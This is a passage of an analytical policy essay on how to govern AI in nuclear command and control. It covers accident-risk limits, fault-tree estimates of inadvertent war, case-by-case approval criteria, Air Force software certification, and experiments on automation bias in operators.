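The United States has had numerical limits on accidental nuclear detonation for more than half a century. According to Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, an early military study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for the smaller atomic bombs.

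By the late 1960s, nobody could be sure what such numbers meant. Some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation assuming that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident. It was unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a weapon's lifetime. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, settled the matter in 1968 with standards that remain essentially unchanged. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook, gives the current version:

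- In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed 1 in a million.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million.

The first two apply only before the weapon receives the signals that enable it, so they don't cover a launch that a misinformed president orders.

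Saltini and Pan's example is close to the first of these standards. A stockpile of 4,000 warheads with a service life of 30 years (both round figures) could meet that standard with a total risk of about 1 in 7.5 million a year. The Pentagon therefore already accepts a numerical limit, at roughly this level, for one kind of nuclear accident.

Soon after 1968, Sandia's safety engineers concluded that they couldn't show whether existing weapons met the standard, because too few accidents had occurred to support a statistical estimate. When they tested components in fires and other harsh conditions, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts forced switches closed.

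The engineers responded by making the weapons easier to analyse. They put the critical parts behind a barrier that electricity can't easily cross. Switches in the barrier, known as strong links, let electricity through only when they receive a signal pattern very unlikely to arise by chance. Other parts, known as weak links, fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. Two safety subsystems that each fail 1 time in 1,000 can then have a combined failure rate of 1 in a million. Weaver warns that this works only if the subsystems are independent, which becomes harder to achieve as a design gets more complex.

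Weaver suggests applying the lessons to command and control, especially the principle that a component should fail in a safe direction. A weak link can always fail towards "no detonation", but a warning system can follow the principle only in part, because one that always failed towards "no attack" would leave a country open to attack. A president's willingness to believe a warning might also depend on an adversary's recent actions, whereas the temperature at which a component melts does not.

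### Estimates of inadvertent war

Nobody has published a full risk assessment of a nuclear command system that uses modern AI. The nearest equivalent is Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), which covers the older danger of false alarms. It estimated how likely the United States or Russia was to launch missiles in response to a mistaken warning of attack by the other.

They used a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Where several things all have to happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them would be enough, the analyst adds their rates. Barrett and colleagues assumed that false alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate, so that the chance of at least one war is:

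P = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

The false-alarm rates came from NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983. In those years, signals from a single sensor system led officers to hold between 43 and 255 missile display conferences, the lowest level of alert, each year. They held either none or two threat assessment conferences each year. No false alarm is known to have led to an American missile attack conference. Barrett and colleagues count one Russian equivalent, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered a response to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket.

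Because so much was uncertain, they gave the model ranges of values and ran it 10,000 times. They also made two different assumptions about when leaders might believe a false alarm.

| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Mean risk per year | Median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only during a US–Russian crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

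The fact that no such war has happened is weak evidence against an estimated risk of 2% a year. At that rate, there would still be a 48% chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without one.

The model also shows how a crisis can weaken the requirement for two independent sensors. Barrett and colleagues cite an account of NORAD's practice in which satellites, radars and strategic intelligence had equal weight, and any two could justify a high-confidence warning. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, one false sensor reading could be enough to justify one. An AI-assisted intelligence summary that wrongly suggested an attack would contribute as much to a false warning as a faulty satellite, though it might not appear in an inventory of warning systems.

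These estimates have serious weaknesses, most of which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. The false-alarm data were already about 30 years old, and NORAD had released none since the mid-1980s. The model treats Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones and most of its variables as independent. It may overestimate how often crises occur, but it also leaves out many ways a war could start.

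The probability of a decision to launch is especially hard to estimate. For events that have never happened, the model starts by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjusts for the number of times the event could have happened but didn't. With the 1995 incident as the only case, this method gives an average launch probability of 1 in 3. Little evidence supports either this figure or the 1 in 1,000 used in the first column of the event tree, but replacing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 3 would raise the result from a tenth of the limit to about 33 times the limit.

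Barrett and colleagues advise readers to put more weight on ranges and trends than on specific values. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the risk itself. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve false alarms, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both secretly lowered their alert levels half the time, the median risk would fall to 0.5%. These comparisons also depend on the model's assumptions, but an error that affects both estimates distorts the comparison less than it distorts either estimate alone.

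### An absolute or a relative limit

Even the bottom of the lower range, 0.001% a year, is 100 times Saltini and Pan's example limit, and the mean of 2% is 200,000 times that limit. If these estimates are roughly right, the United States and Russia were far over the limit before anyone added a language model.

It is therefore unclear how the limit would work. Saltini and Pan's stated goal is relative, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, but their numerical limit is absolute. They insist that the outcome matters whether a command system relies on floppy disks or advanced AI. The goal and the limit can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose today's risk is 1% a year and a new classifier would halve it by removing false alarms. The classifier would meet the relative goal, but the system containing it would still have 50,000 times the risk that the limit allows. Rejecting the classifier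 for that reason would leave everyone in more danger.

A relative limit has the opposite problem. If an AI tool raised the risk from 1% to 1.001% a year, the increase would be 100 times the proposed limit, yet no one could detect it against a baseline that might be anywhere from 0.001% to 7%. The US government doesn't seem to have a better figure. A 2016 RAND report by Barrett, as summarised by the Harvard project Russia Matters, found no sign that the government had an established method for estimating the likelihood of a mistaken nuclear war.

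Comparing the same system with and without AI avoids part of this difficulty. In the worked example, letting operators rely on the AI picture makes the risk 50 times higher whether leaders act on false data 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 3. That unknown probability cancels out as long as the AI doesn't change how leaders behave. A rule that new AI must not raise the estimated risk would be much easier to apply than the absolute limit, but a state could satisfy it forever while keeping a dangerous system.

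A third possibility is to limit only the risk that AI contributes, by adding up the risk from the branches in which an AI error starts or worsens the chain. This needs no baseline, but it doesn't count the accidents that AI prevents. It also requires analysts to know where AI is used, including in the intelligence offices and shared databases outside NC3.

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, includes those neighbouring systems in her approach. She would assess the model's properties together with where the state uses it and how much human control and backup surround it. She also proposes that a failure of AI should never lead to catastrophe. This makes more sense as a design rule that no AI failure should be able to cause a launch unless something else also fails, because no probability above zero can satisfy a literal "never".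 Such a rule could accompany a numerical limit, and might guide a separate approach that sorts uses of AI by their consequences.

### Thirty million years without an accident

Experience alone could never show that a state meets the limit. After n independent years without an accident, the upper limit on the annual risk, at 95% confidence, is:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 37 years in Barrett and colleagues' study, this gives about 8%. Lowering that to 1 in 10 million would require an n of about 30 million years. The command system would also have to stay the same throughout, but a software update can change it overnight.

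Supporters of a numerical limit would, like Sandia's engineers, test each safeguard separately and combine the results. In the worked example, showing that operators miss false data less than 1 time in 100 would take about 300 realistic exercises without a miss. That would be expensive but possible, and experiments on how people supervise automation can help with the estimate.

The same method fails for the last step. Showing that leaders act on false data less than 1 time in 1,000 would take about 3,000 realistic tests, and there have been very few leaders to test. A president who knows that a warning is part of an exercise may also behave differently. Analysts would therefore have to use judgement to estimate one of the most important numbers in the tree. A cautious regulator could assume that leaders always believe a warning that reaches them, and require the earlier safeguards to meet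 the limit by themselves. In the first column of the example, those safeguards alone leave a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which they would have to reduce by a factor of 100.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has long studied the risk of nuclear war, argues that even estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100 can help settle whether deterrence is reasonably safe. Such estimates can distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 1 in 100 million. But enforcing Saltini and Pan's example would sometimes require distinguishing 1 in 5 million from 1 in 20 million, and estimates this rough can't do that.

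A risk assessment is also better at showing that a system is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. One well-supported path to accidental launch with a risk above the limit is enough to reject a design. To approve one, analysts have to find every important path, and they cannot know which ones they have missed. Someone assessing NORAD in 1978 might easily have left out the training tape that caused the next year's false alarm.

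### People, organisations and adversaries

Hellman also argues that nuclear deterrence is harder to assess than a power plant because crises vary in severity, whereas a cooling pump either works or doesn't. It is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous. Many of the steps towards war also depend on human behaviour.

Reactor regulators never fully solved this problem either. In 1987 the NRC's safety advisers wanted a separate objective for how well people ran a plant, because the existing methods mostly assessed its design. The Commission agreed in 1990 that the quality of operation was vital, but treated it as a major uncertainty that nobody could quantify in the same way as design. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* similarly argues that risk assessments for American nuclear weapons are subjective and may not adequately consider human error.

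Barrett and colleagues mention two incidents that show what an assessment could miss. In 2007 a US aircraft carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles by mistake. In 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles for 45 minutes. Component failure rates would have been little help in predicting the 2007 flight, which happened because several groups of people failed to check what they were handling.

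Deliberate interference is even harder to include in a numerical limit. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. For AI in nuclear command, that would exclude one of the main dangers, since an adversary can poison training data or build decoys to exploit a particular model. An adversary also chooses when to attack and looks for the weakest safeguard, so a failure rate from random tests would be too low.

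Saltini and Pan accept that risk assessment handles human, organisational and cultural failures poorly. They would therefore keep some prescriptive rules, along with what reactor engineers call defence in depth, or layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail at the same time. This is sensible, but it means a numerical limit can't replace fixed rules. A state would still need, for example, to keep a sensor feed that no AI has processed, partly because nobody can reliably calculate what would happen without one.

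### Who may accept the risk

A risk assessment can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Hellman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, examined a 1957 Sandia report on accidental nuclear explosions. The report's standard allowed an accident risk if the expected number of deaths each year was no greater than the number of Americans killed by natural disasters. He calculated that this standard would allow a risk of full-scale nuclear war of about 1 in 200,000 a year. He thought the actual risk was at least 100 times higher. Saltini and Pan's example is 50 times stricter than the 1957 standard.

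Averages of this sort can make a catastrophe look minor. If an accidental launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, a risk of 1 in 10 million a year would mean an average of ten deaths a year, far fewer than many countries accept on their roads. But road deaths leave a society that can still care for the victims' families. The NRC's advisers proposed in 1980 giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once, and the argument for doing so is much stronger for a war that could end modern civilisation.

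The 1957 standard is also flawed because it compares the risk with American deaths from natural disasters, as though only Americans had to find it acceptable. A reactor regulator sets limits mainly for people in its own country, who use the electricity and can vote for a government that would change the rules. But a mistaken launch by Russia or the United States could cause famine in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no say in how either state uses AI, because smoke from burning cities could reduce harvests around the world for years.

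Supporters of nuclear deterrence can answer that it also prevents large wars and that other countries share in that benefit. This may justify imposing some risk on those countries, especially allies who have chosen American protection. The argument is weaker for the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which have rejected that bargain. It also doesn't justify extra risk from a particular AI tool unless the tool makes deterrence work better or war less likely.

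Saltini argues that non-nuclear states should take part in the debate. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a number first, as she and Pan suggest, other governments would at least have a figure to challenge. They would also have reason to ask about the combined risk, because nine nuclear-armed states that each just met a limit of 1 in 10 million a year would together impose a risk of about 1 in 1.1 million. But outsiders couldn't tell whether any of the nine had met the limit without access to the secret data behind the estimates. Saltini and Pan concede that even the lowest achievable risk might be unacceptable to humanity, in which case no safe configuration would exist, with or without AI.

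## The case for judging each use of AI separately

A government could examine each proposed use of AI in nuclear command and accept or refuse the risk of that use alone. A complete ban would rule out even a word processor that finishes a clerk's sentences, and a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch would require probabilities that nobody has.

Herbert Lin of Stanford University makes the fullest case for judging each use separately in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He treats machine learning as another way of programming a computer, so a state could use it anywhere in its nuclear forces where it already uses computers. He thinks letting AI decide on a launch would be absurd, while using it for autocomplete is uncontroversial. Most serious proposals lie between these extremes, and he thinks whether they are acceptable depends on the particular system and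 job.

### Lin's six criteria

Lin doubts that anyone could verify an international agreement, but a government can restrain itself, and he gives six signs that a use is less risky:

- Mistakes would cost little.
- Companies already do something similar, so the military can borrow their experience and their measures of success.
- People have enough time to review the output before they act on it.
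- Reviewers can check the output against a clear ground truth, meaning a fact that settles whether it was right.
- The rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails.
- People can recognise a dangerous failure and limit the damage by some means that doesn't depend on the AI.

The third criterion favours choosing targets for a plan written in advance over choosing them in real time. The fourth favours tasks such as finding the best route for a cruise missile over judging what an adversary intends, which Lin considers inherently risky for AI.

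Lin calls the criteria incommensurate because they share no common unit that would let a reviewer trade one against another. He suggests considering them together, and says that a use is more likely to make sense the more of them it meets. In practice this is close to counting the criteria, which gives each one the same weight. Having a commercial equivalent could then partly offset a use's catastrophic stakes.

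### Launch policy changes the answer

The same program can be acceptable in one country and reckless in another. Lin argues that judging AI in nuclear command requires considering the country's posture, by which he means its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. His main example is silo missiles, which a president may feel pressure to launch on warning of an attack. Giving up these missiles would remove that pressure, though Lin takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

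Giving up silo missiles would improve a warning program's results on three of his criteria with no change to its code. A false alarm would do less harm, people would have longer to review it, and leaders could limit the damage by waiting to see whether anything exploded.

An approval given in peacetime may therefore not hold in a crisis, when a government puts its forces on higher alert. One state's judgment may also not suit another state. An earlier paper, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that each state's use of AI would depend partly on its "level of risk acceptance". This is realistic, but such differences leave every country exposed to the choices of the nuclear power that accepts the most risk.

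### Three uses compared

Lin's example of a low-stakes use is predictive maintenance. The table also applies his criteria to software that filters missile tracks and to a language model that summarises intelligence in a crisis.

| Criterion | Predictive maintenance | Missile-track filtering | Language-model summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small stakes | Yes, for most parts | No | No |
| Commercial precedent | Yes | Partly | Yes |
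| Time for human review | Yes | Minutes at most in an attack | Minutes or days, depending on the crisis |
| Clear test of success | Yes | For test launches, but not for a nuclear attack | For faithfulness to the reports, but not for an enemy's intentions |
| Works without the AI | Yes | If staff can still see and handle every track | If the original reports come with it |
| Means of limiting damage | Yes | A separate sensor | A second summary written without AI, if there is time |

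Predictive maintenance is clearly an acceptable use of AI. A program uses sensor readings and repair records to predict which part will fail. If the prediction is wrong, mechanics usually replace a good part or deal with an unexpected breakdown. They can inspect the part to check the prediction, and can go back to a fixed schedule if the program stops working.

A single predictive maintenance model might make the same mistake about a part in every missile. The Air Force could guard against this by using the model only to move replacements earlier than the fixed schedule, never later. This would give up some of the savings, which come partly from leaving parts in place until just before they fail.

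Whether AI filtering of missile tracks is acceptable depends on whether a classifier such as Northrop's labels doubtful tracks or hides them. Only operators who still see every track can catch the classifier's mistakes or work without it.

Staffing also matters. If the Space Force reduced its crews to match the 80% cut in Northrop's trial, a classifier failure would leave them with about five times as many tracks as they were staffed for. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, wants warning systems to keep working if their AI fails. That would require enough trained people as well as a way to switch off the software.

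Lin's criteria also omit the risk of doing without the AI. Without it, operators swamped by false alarms may miss a real event. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop recommended comparing AI with changes in doctrine, reorganisation and simpler technical upgrades. For missile tracks, the Space Force could instead hire more operators or buy another sensor. On balance, there is a good case for accepting a classifier that labels tracks and refusing one that hides them.

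Lin is warier of AI that combines all the sensor data and decides whether an attack is under way. He thinks such a system would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the readings that a real one would produce. He is right if the AI received the same corrupted data as NORAD's screens. But the satellites and radars showed no missiles that day, so a program connected directly to them might have detected the mismatch.

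When leaders have only minutes to decide, the criteria clearly rule out relying on the language-model summary, because nobody could check it in time. The criteria give no clear answer for a slower crisis. Staff could compare the summary with the original reports, but someone who reads all the reports has little need for a summary. Checking one summary in ten would show roughly how often the model makes mistakes, but nine in ten of the faulty summaries would still go through unchecked.

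Counting how many criteria each use meets gives a strange result. If the criteria are applied generously, a summary in a slow crisis meets five of the six and fails only on stakes. The track filter meets fewer, because its operators have less time and it has no close commercial equivalent. Yet a misleading summary could do at least as much harm as a false track, and there would be no second sensor to check it against.

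A better rule would apply the other criteria more strictly as the stakes rise. For a high-stakes use, a government could require time for review, a clear test and an independent way to catch errors, and treat commercial precedent as merely helpful. Under that rule, a model in a slow crisis might report what the documents contain and link to each one, while a named analyst judged the adversary's intentions.

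### Testing a use before approving it

Reviewers also need a way to find out whether a system has what Lin tells them to look for. The workshop's participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for assessing proposals to put AI into NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard Pentagon framework that would test for three hazards.

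- False output: testers would measure how often a model confidently invents things, using data like those it would meet in service. Public tests wouldn't be enough, because the relevant data may be secret.
- Human–AI interaction: testers would watch for operators who defer to the machine, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- Information security: testers would attack the system in known ways and observe how both the software and its operators respond.

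Several bodies would write the framework together, including STRATCOM, the Pentagon's advanced research agency DARPA, and the agency that maintains American warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. The memo also proposes adding that office and DARPA to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal, so that people who understand AI are involved before the big decisions.

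The memo treats AI models of ageing warheads as less risky to operations than AI in early warning or decision support. But a poorly secured warhead model could leak weapon secrets, a danger that none of Lin's six criteria covers directly. The workshop, by contrast, counted early warning among the lower-stakes areas when the software was rule-based and merged several data streams. Both judgements are reasonable because the same function can contain both a simple program and an opaque one. This is a good reason to assess particular uses instead of whole functions.

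The proposal has two weaknesses. It sets no limit on false output, so someone would still have to decide how much is too much. It would also have STRATCOM help judge tools that its own commanders want, although the other office might provide some independence.

### How the Air Force certifies nuclear equipment

The United States already judges much of its nuclear equipment item by item. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last revised in March 2026, a new item or a modification goes through these steps:

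1. The office developing it describes the change and gives its own view of whether the change affects nuclear certification.
2. Nuclear specialists review that statement. If they think certification is necessary, they set out the requirements, and the office writes a detailed plan for meeting them.
3. Engineers and safety officials check that the item works properly with the weapon and meets the safety criteria, and that its safety rules and technical manuals are in order.
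4. The command that will use it trains and screens the crews, then inspects the first unit.
5. The Air Force adds the item to a master list. Units may use only certified items in nuclear operations.

The Department of the Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, changed August 2022) sets separate rules for software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon. Under these rules, launch or release requires two distinct human actions that nobody could perform by accident.

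The most critical programs get the strictest check. A team from a different company or agency looks for sabotage as well as mistakes, rebuilds the program from its source code, and compares the result bit for bit with what the developer delivered. The developer can't hire anyone from that team to work on the same project for at least three years.

Responsibility for the remaining risk is divided among several officials.

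| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| The design is safe | Air Force Safety Center |
| A program may depart from the software rules | The center's nuclear weapons safety branch |
| The weapon system's safety rules are acceptable | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| The first unit is ready | The command that will use the system |
| Certification is complete | Commander of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center |

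These officials accept that some risk will remain. An older Department of Defense manual, for example, required "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". It also required a department study group to identify every safety criterion that a system failed to meet or that someone had waived. A written list of exceptions would be useful for AI too, because it would show who had accepted which risk.

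But the software rules mainly protect the path between a human command and the weapon. The functions they list don't include early warning or intelligence summaries. An official who certifies a bomber's software isn't accepting the risk that an intelligence summary will mislead the president who sends the bomber.

### Trained models under the software rules

The manual's general software requirements don't mention AI or machine learning. They suit code that a person wrote and another person can read. Developers must write new software in Ada, C or C++, and the program must not change its own instructions. Software that cancels a launch signal or makes a weapon safe must not use any algorithm with a random element.

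A trained model could meet several of these requirements. A programmer could write it in C and freeze its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that the same input always gave the same output. The Air Force counts parameter and data files that affect a weapon system's operation as software, so the rules would probably apply to the model's parameters too.

The model would have much more trouble meeting the requirement that independent reviewers can easily understand and audit the source code. They could read the short program that runs the model, but as Lin explains, people generally can't turn the learned numbers into rules they understand. For the most critical software, reviewers also have to verify that it performs its authorised functions "and nothing else", which nobody knows how to show for a large neural network. A model that kept learning in service would also soon differ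 from the certified version.

The rules therefore nearly ban large trained models from the most critical software without mentioning them, although a developer could ask for an exception to a requirement. The rules may have changed since then. According to a photo caption in the Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), engineers were rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish it later that year.

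The Air Force doesn't require nuclear safety design certification for aircraft mission-planning software, because the operator expresses human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. This exemption is important for unnoticed influence because an AI tool could suggest the target and route, and an officer could type them in. The exemption is sensible if the officer checks the suggestion independently. If the officer merely copies it, the software is exempt from certification because a human is involved, even though that human hasn't checked its output.

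### The assessments Congress ordered

Under section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to create a broader, standard framework for assessing its AI models by 1 June 2027 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A team of Pentagon technology officials must set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk" and create a process for submitting and approving uses. The department must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

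This is close to Lin's approach, but Congress left the important terms undefined and set no performance standard. The schedule is also slow, since companies release new models several times a year. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the security rules in the same act with Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo, which contained the line "speed wins".

The definition of a major system may be a bigger problem for nuclear command. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department. A tool that helps a few dozen warning officers, or the handful of people who brief the president, could have too few users to count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and that it isn't clear how the Pentagon would assess them.

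The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform easily passes the threshold. But approving it for office work would do little to establish whether an analyst should use it to summarise reports on a rival's missile bases. The approval process could deal with this if the Pentagon made staff submit each new use, even of a tool it had already approved.

### Harmless parts, dangerous whole

A command system could be dangerous even if a reviewer correctly approved every use of AI in it. For example, an AI program might recommend taking a radar out of service for repairs. A missile-track filter then has only infrared data and gives a false track a high score. A language model shortens the warning report and leaves out the missing radar. The leader reads a high-confidence report without knowing that it depends on one sensor. Each program might have passed its own review, because the maintenance program was right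 about the radar, the filter worked well with both sensors, and the summary contained no false statement.

Small risks also add up. If each of 200 independent uses had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a serious false warning, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200 ≈ 1 in 500 a year

A reviewer who saw only one use at a time might reasonably call each risk negligible. Testing every combination isn't practical either, because 200 uses make 19,900 pairs, even before counting groups of three. Reviewers would have less to examine if they knew where the data go. If each program sends its output to three others, there are 600 connections. Examining them would be a lot of work, but engineers could do it, giving priority to the connections that lead towards a warning or a decision.

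The map would be hard to draw. Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that even the fullest descriptions omit a "staggering number" of networks and sensors outside NC3. Participants in the 2025 workshop also warned that AI models and their analyses could spread between conventional and nuclear systems and be used in ways nobody intended.

The Air Force's software rules partly address the problem. The Safety Center can order new tests when changes to several uncertified components, even if spread over many software releases, might together affect a critical signal to a weapon. The manual has no similar rule for changes that might together mislead a warning officer, but the Pentagon could adopt one.

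The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* is about such combined effects. The network, a London think tank, considers AI alongside cyberattacks, deepfakes, quantum technology and anti-satellite weapons. It recommends a measure for each risk and adds open questions for a government to ask itself.

Some of these measures would make individual approvals more reliable. States should define a technology's uses and keep to them throughout its life, to limit the spread of an approved tool into new jobs. They should have parallel backup systems and procedures for people to take over. The network also asks whether a state has a way to measure overreliance on its technology. For missile tracks, an obvious measure would be how often operators overrule the software when it is wrong.

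A self-assessment is weak because the government judges its own answers. Many of the questions ask how "comprehensive" or "robust" a measure is, and an official can always rate it highly. The network also wants states to pledge not to put AI into NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy", but doesn't specify how reliable it must be.

Fail-safe reviews could provide a more independent check. In these reviews, independent reviewers periodically examine nuclear systems to find and reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that each state can conduct its own review without negotiating with anyone. Because the reviews cover the whole system, they can look for dangers that a review of a single AI application would miss.

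Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI also interacts across nuclear systems instead of staying in one piece of hardware. She wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that account for this. Such a review would have to follow information from the sensor or analyst to the leader, including through offices formally outside NC3.

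The danger that AI uses pose in combination is therefore a strong objection to reviewing them only one at a time, but a weaker one if reviewers also examine the whole system. Reviewers would probably still miss an analyst's undeclared use of a chatbot, and a review every few years can't keep up with models that change every few months. Governments could reduce this second problem by making an approval expire when the supplier changes the model, when its output goes to a new office, or when the state changes its launch policy.

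## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Fixed limits, numerical limits and case-by-case approval all depend on people catching at least some of the machine's mistakes. But automation bias leads people to accept wrong output. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject correct output even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are.

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick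 Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

Most earlier experiments on automation bias used small American samples and did not concern war. Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

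Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants heard that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

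People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a military staff may trust AI too much soon after adopting it, when everyone has used it a few times and few have seen it fail.

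But this curve counts every change of mind, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't show how often the AI misled people. Participants also chose between two answers and got only 53% of the practice rounds right, so many were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice. People who got every practice round right switched their answer on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. A trained radar officer should have firmer first impressions than most of the sample.

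### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
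| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The middle row, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, is the most relevant to nuclear command. It adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets did much better than the public, but they still followed the AI in about one in 12 cases where they could have seen it was wrong. That is roughly eight times the rate assumed for careful operators in the earlier event tree, though officers in a real warning centre would have colleagues and more than ten seconds.

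The last row seems to show that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and Kahn and colleagues read it that way. But the row probably overstates distrust. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their total for the cadets, 516 rounds, is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count may therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

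It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all of them about AI, and they knew more about it than the public did. But the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had chosen a military career, and the members of the public came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference.

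### Israeli soldiers and distrust

The largest of these studies of military personnel suggests that they distrust AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

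This is hard to reconcile with some accounts of the war in Gaza. The article mentions reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that listed suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If the reports were right, soldiers who are sceptical in an experiment may approve targets quickly in a war, when their commanders want results. Either way, a commander's rules may matter more than an operator's attitude to AI.

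Distrust is also different from good judgement. A soldier who rejects half of all recommendations at random will stop half of the bad ones and half of the good ones. If nuclear officers became more distrustful as the stakes rose, they would be less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a real attack. Petrov's doubts were correct in 1983, but the experiments don't show that distrustful people can tell when their doubts are justified.

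### Time pressure

The aircraft tests can't show the effect of time pressure alone, because everyone had a time limit and the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. A medical study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), isolates that effect better because it tested people with and without time pressure as they used AI to help assess tissue samples. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong AI advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, because they moved their estimates further towards the AI's.

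AI support also seemed to reduce the harm from time pressure, which clearly hurt performance when participants worked alone. A hospital might accept that trade because it treats many patients and can measure the average result. In missile warning, a better average is less reassuring because one large error at the wrong moment could outweigh years of slightly better readings.

### Whether more accurate AI makes this better or worse

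People get less practice at catching errors as errors become rarer. Suppose an officer reviews ten AI outputs per shift. If one output in 100 is wrong, the officer will encounter an error about once every ten shifts. If one in 10,000 is wrong, that becomes about once every 1,000 shifts, which is longer than most military postings.

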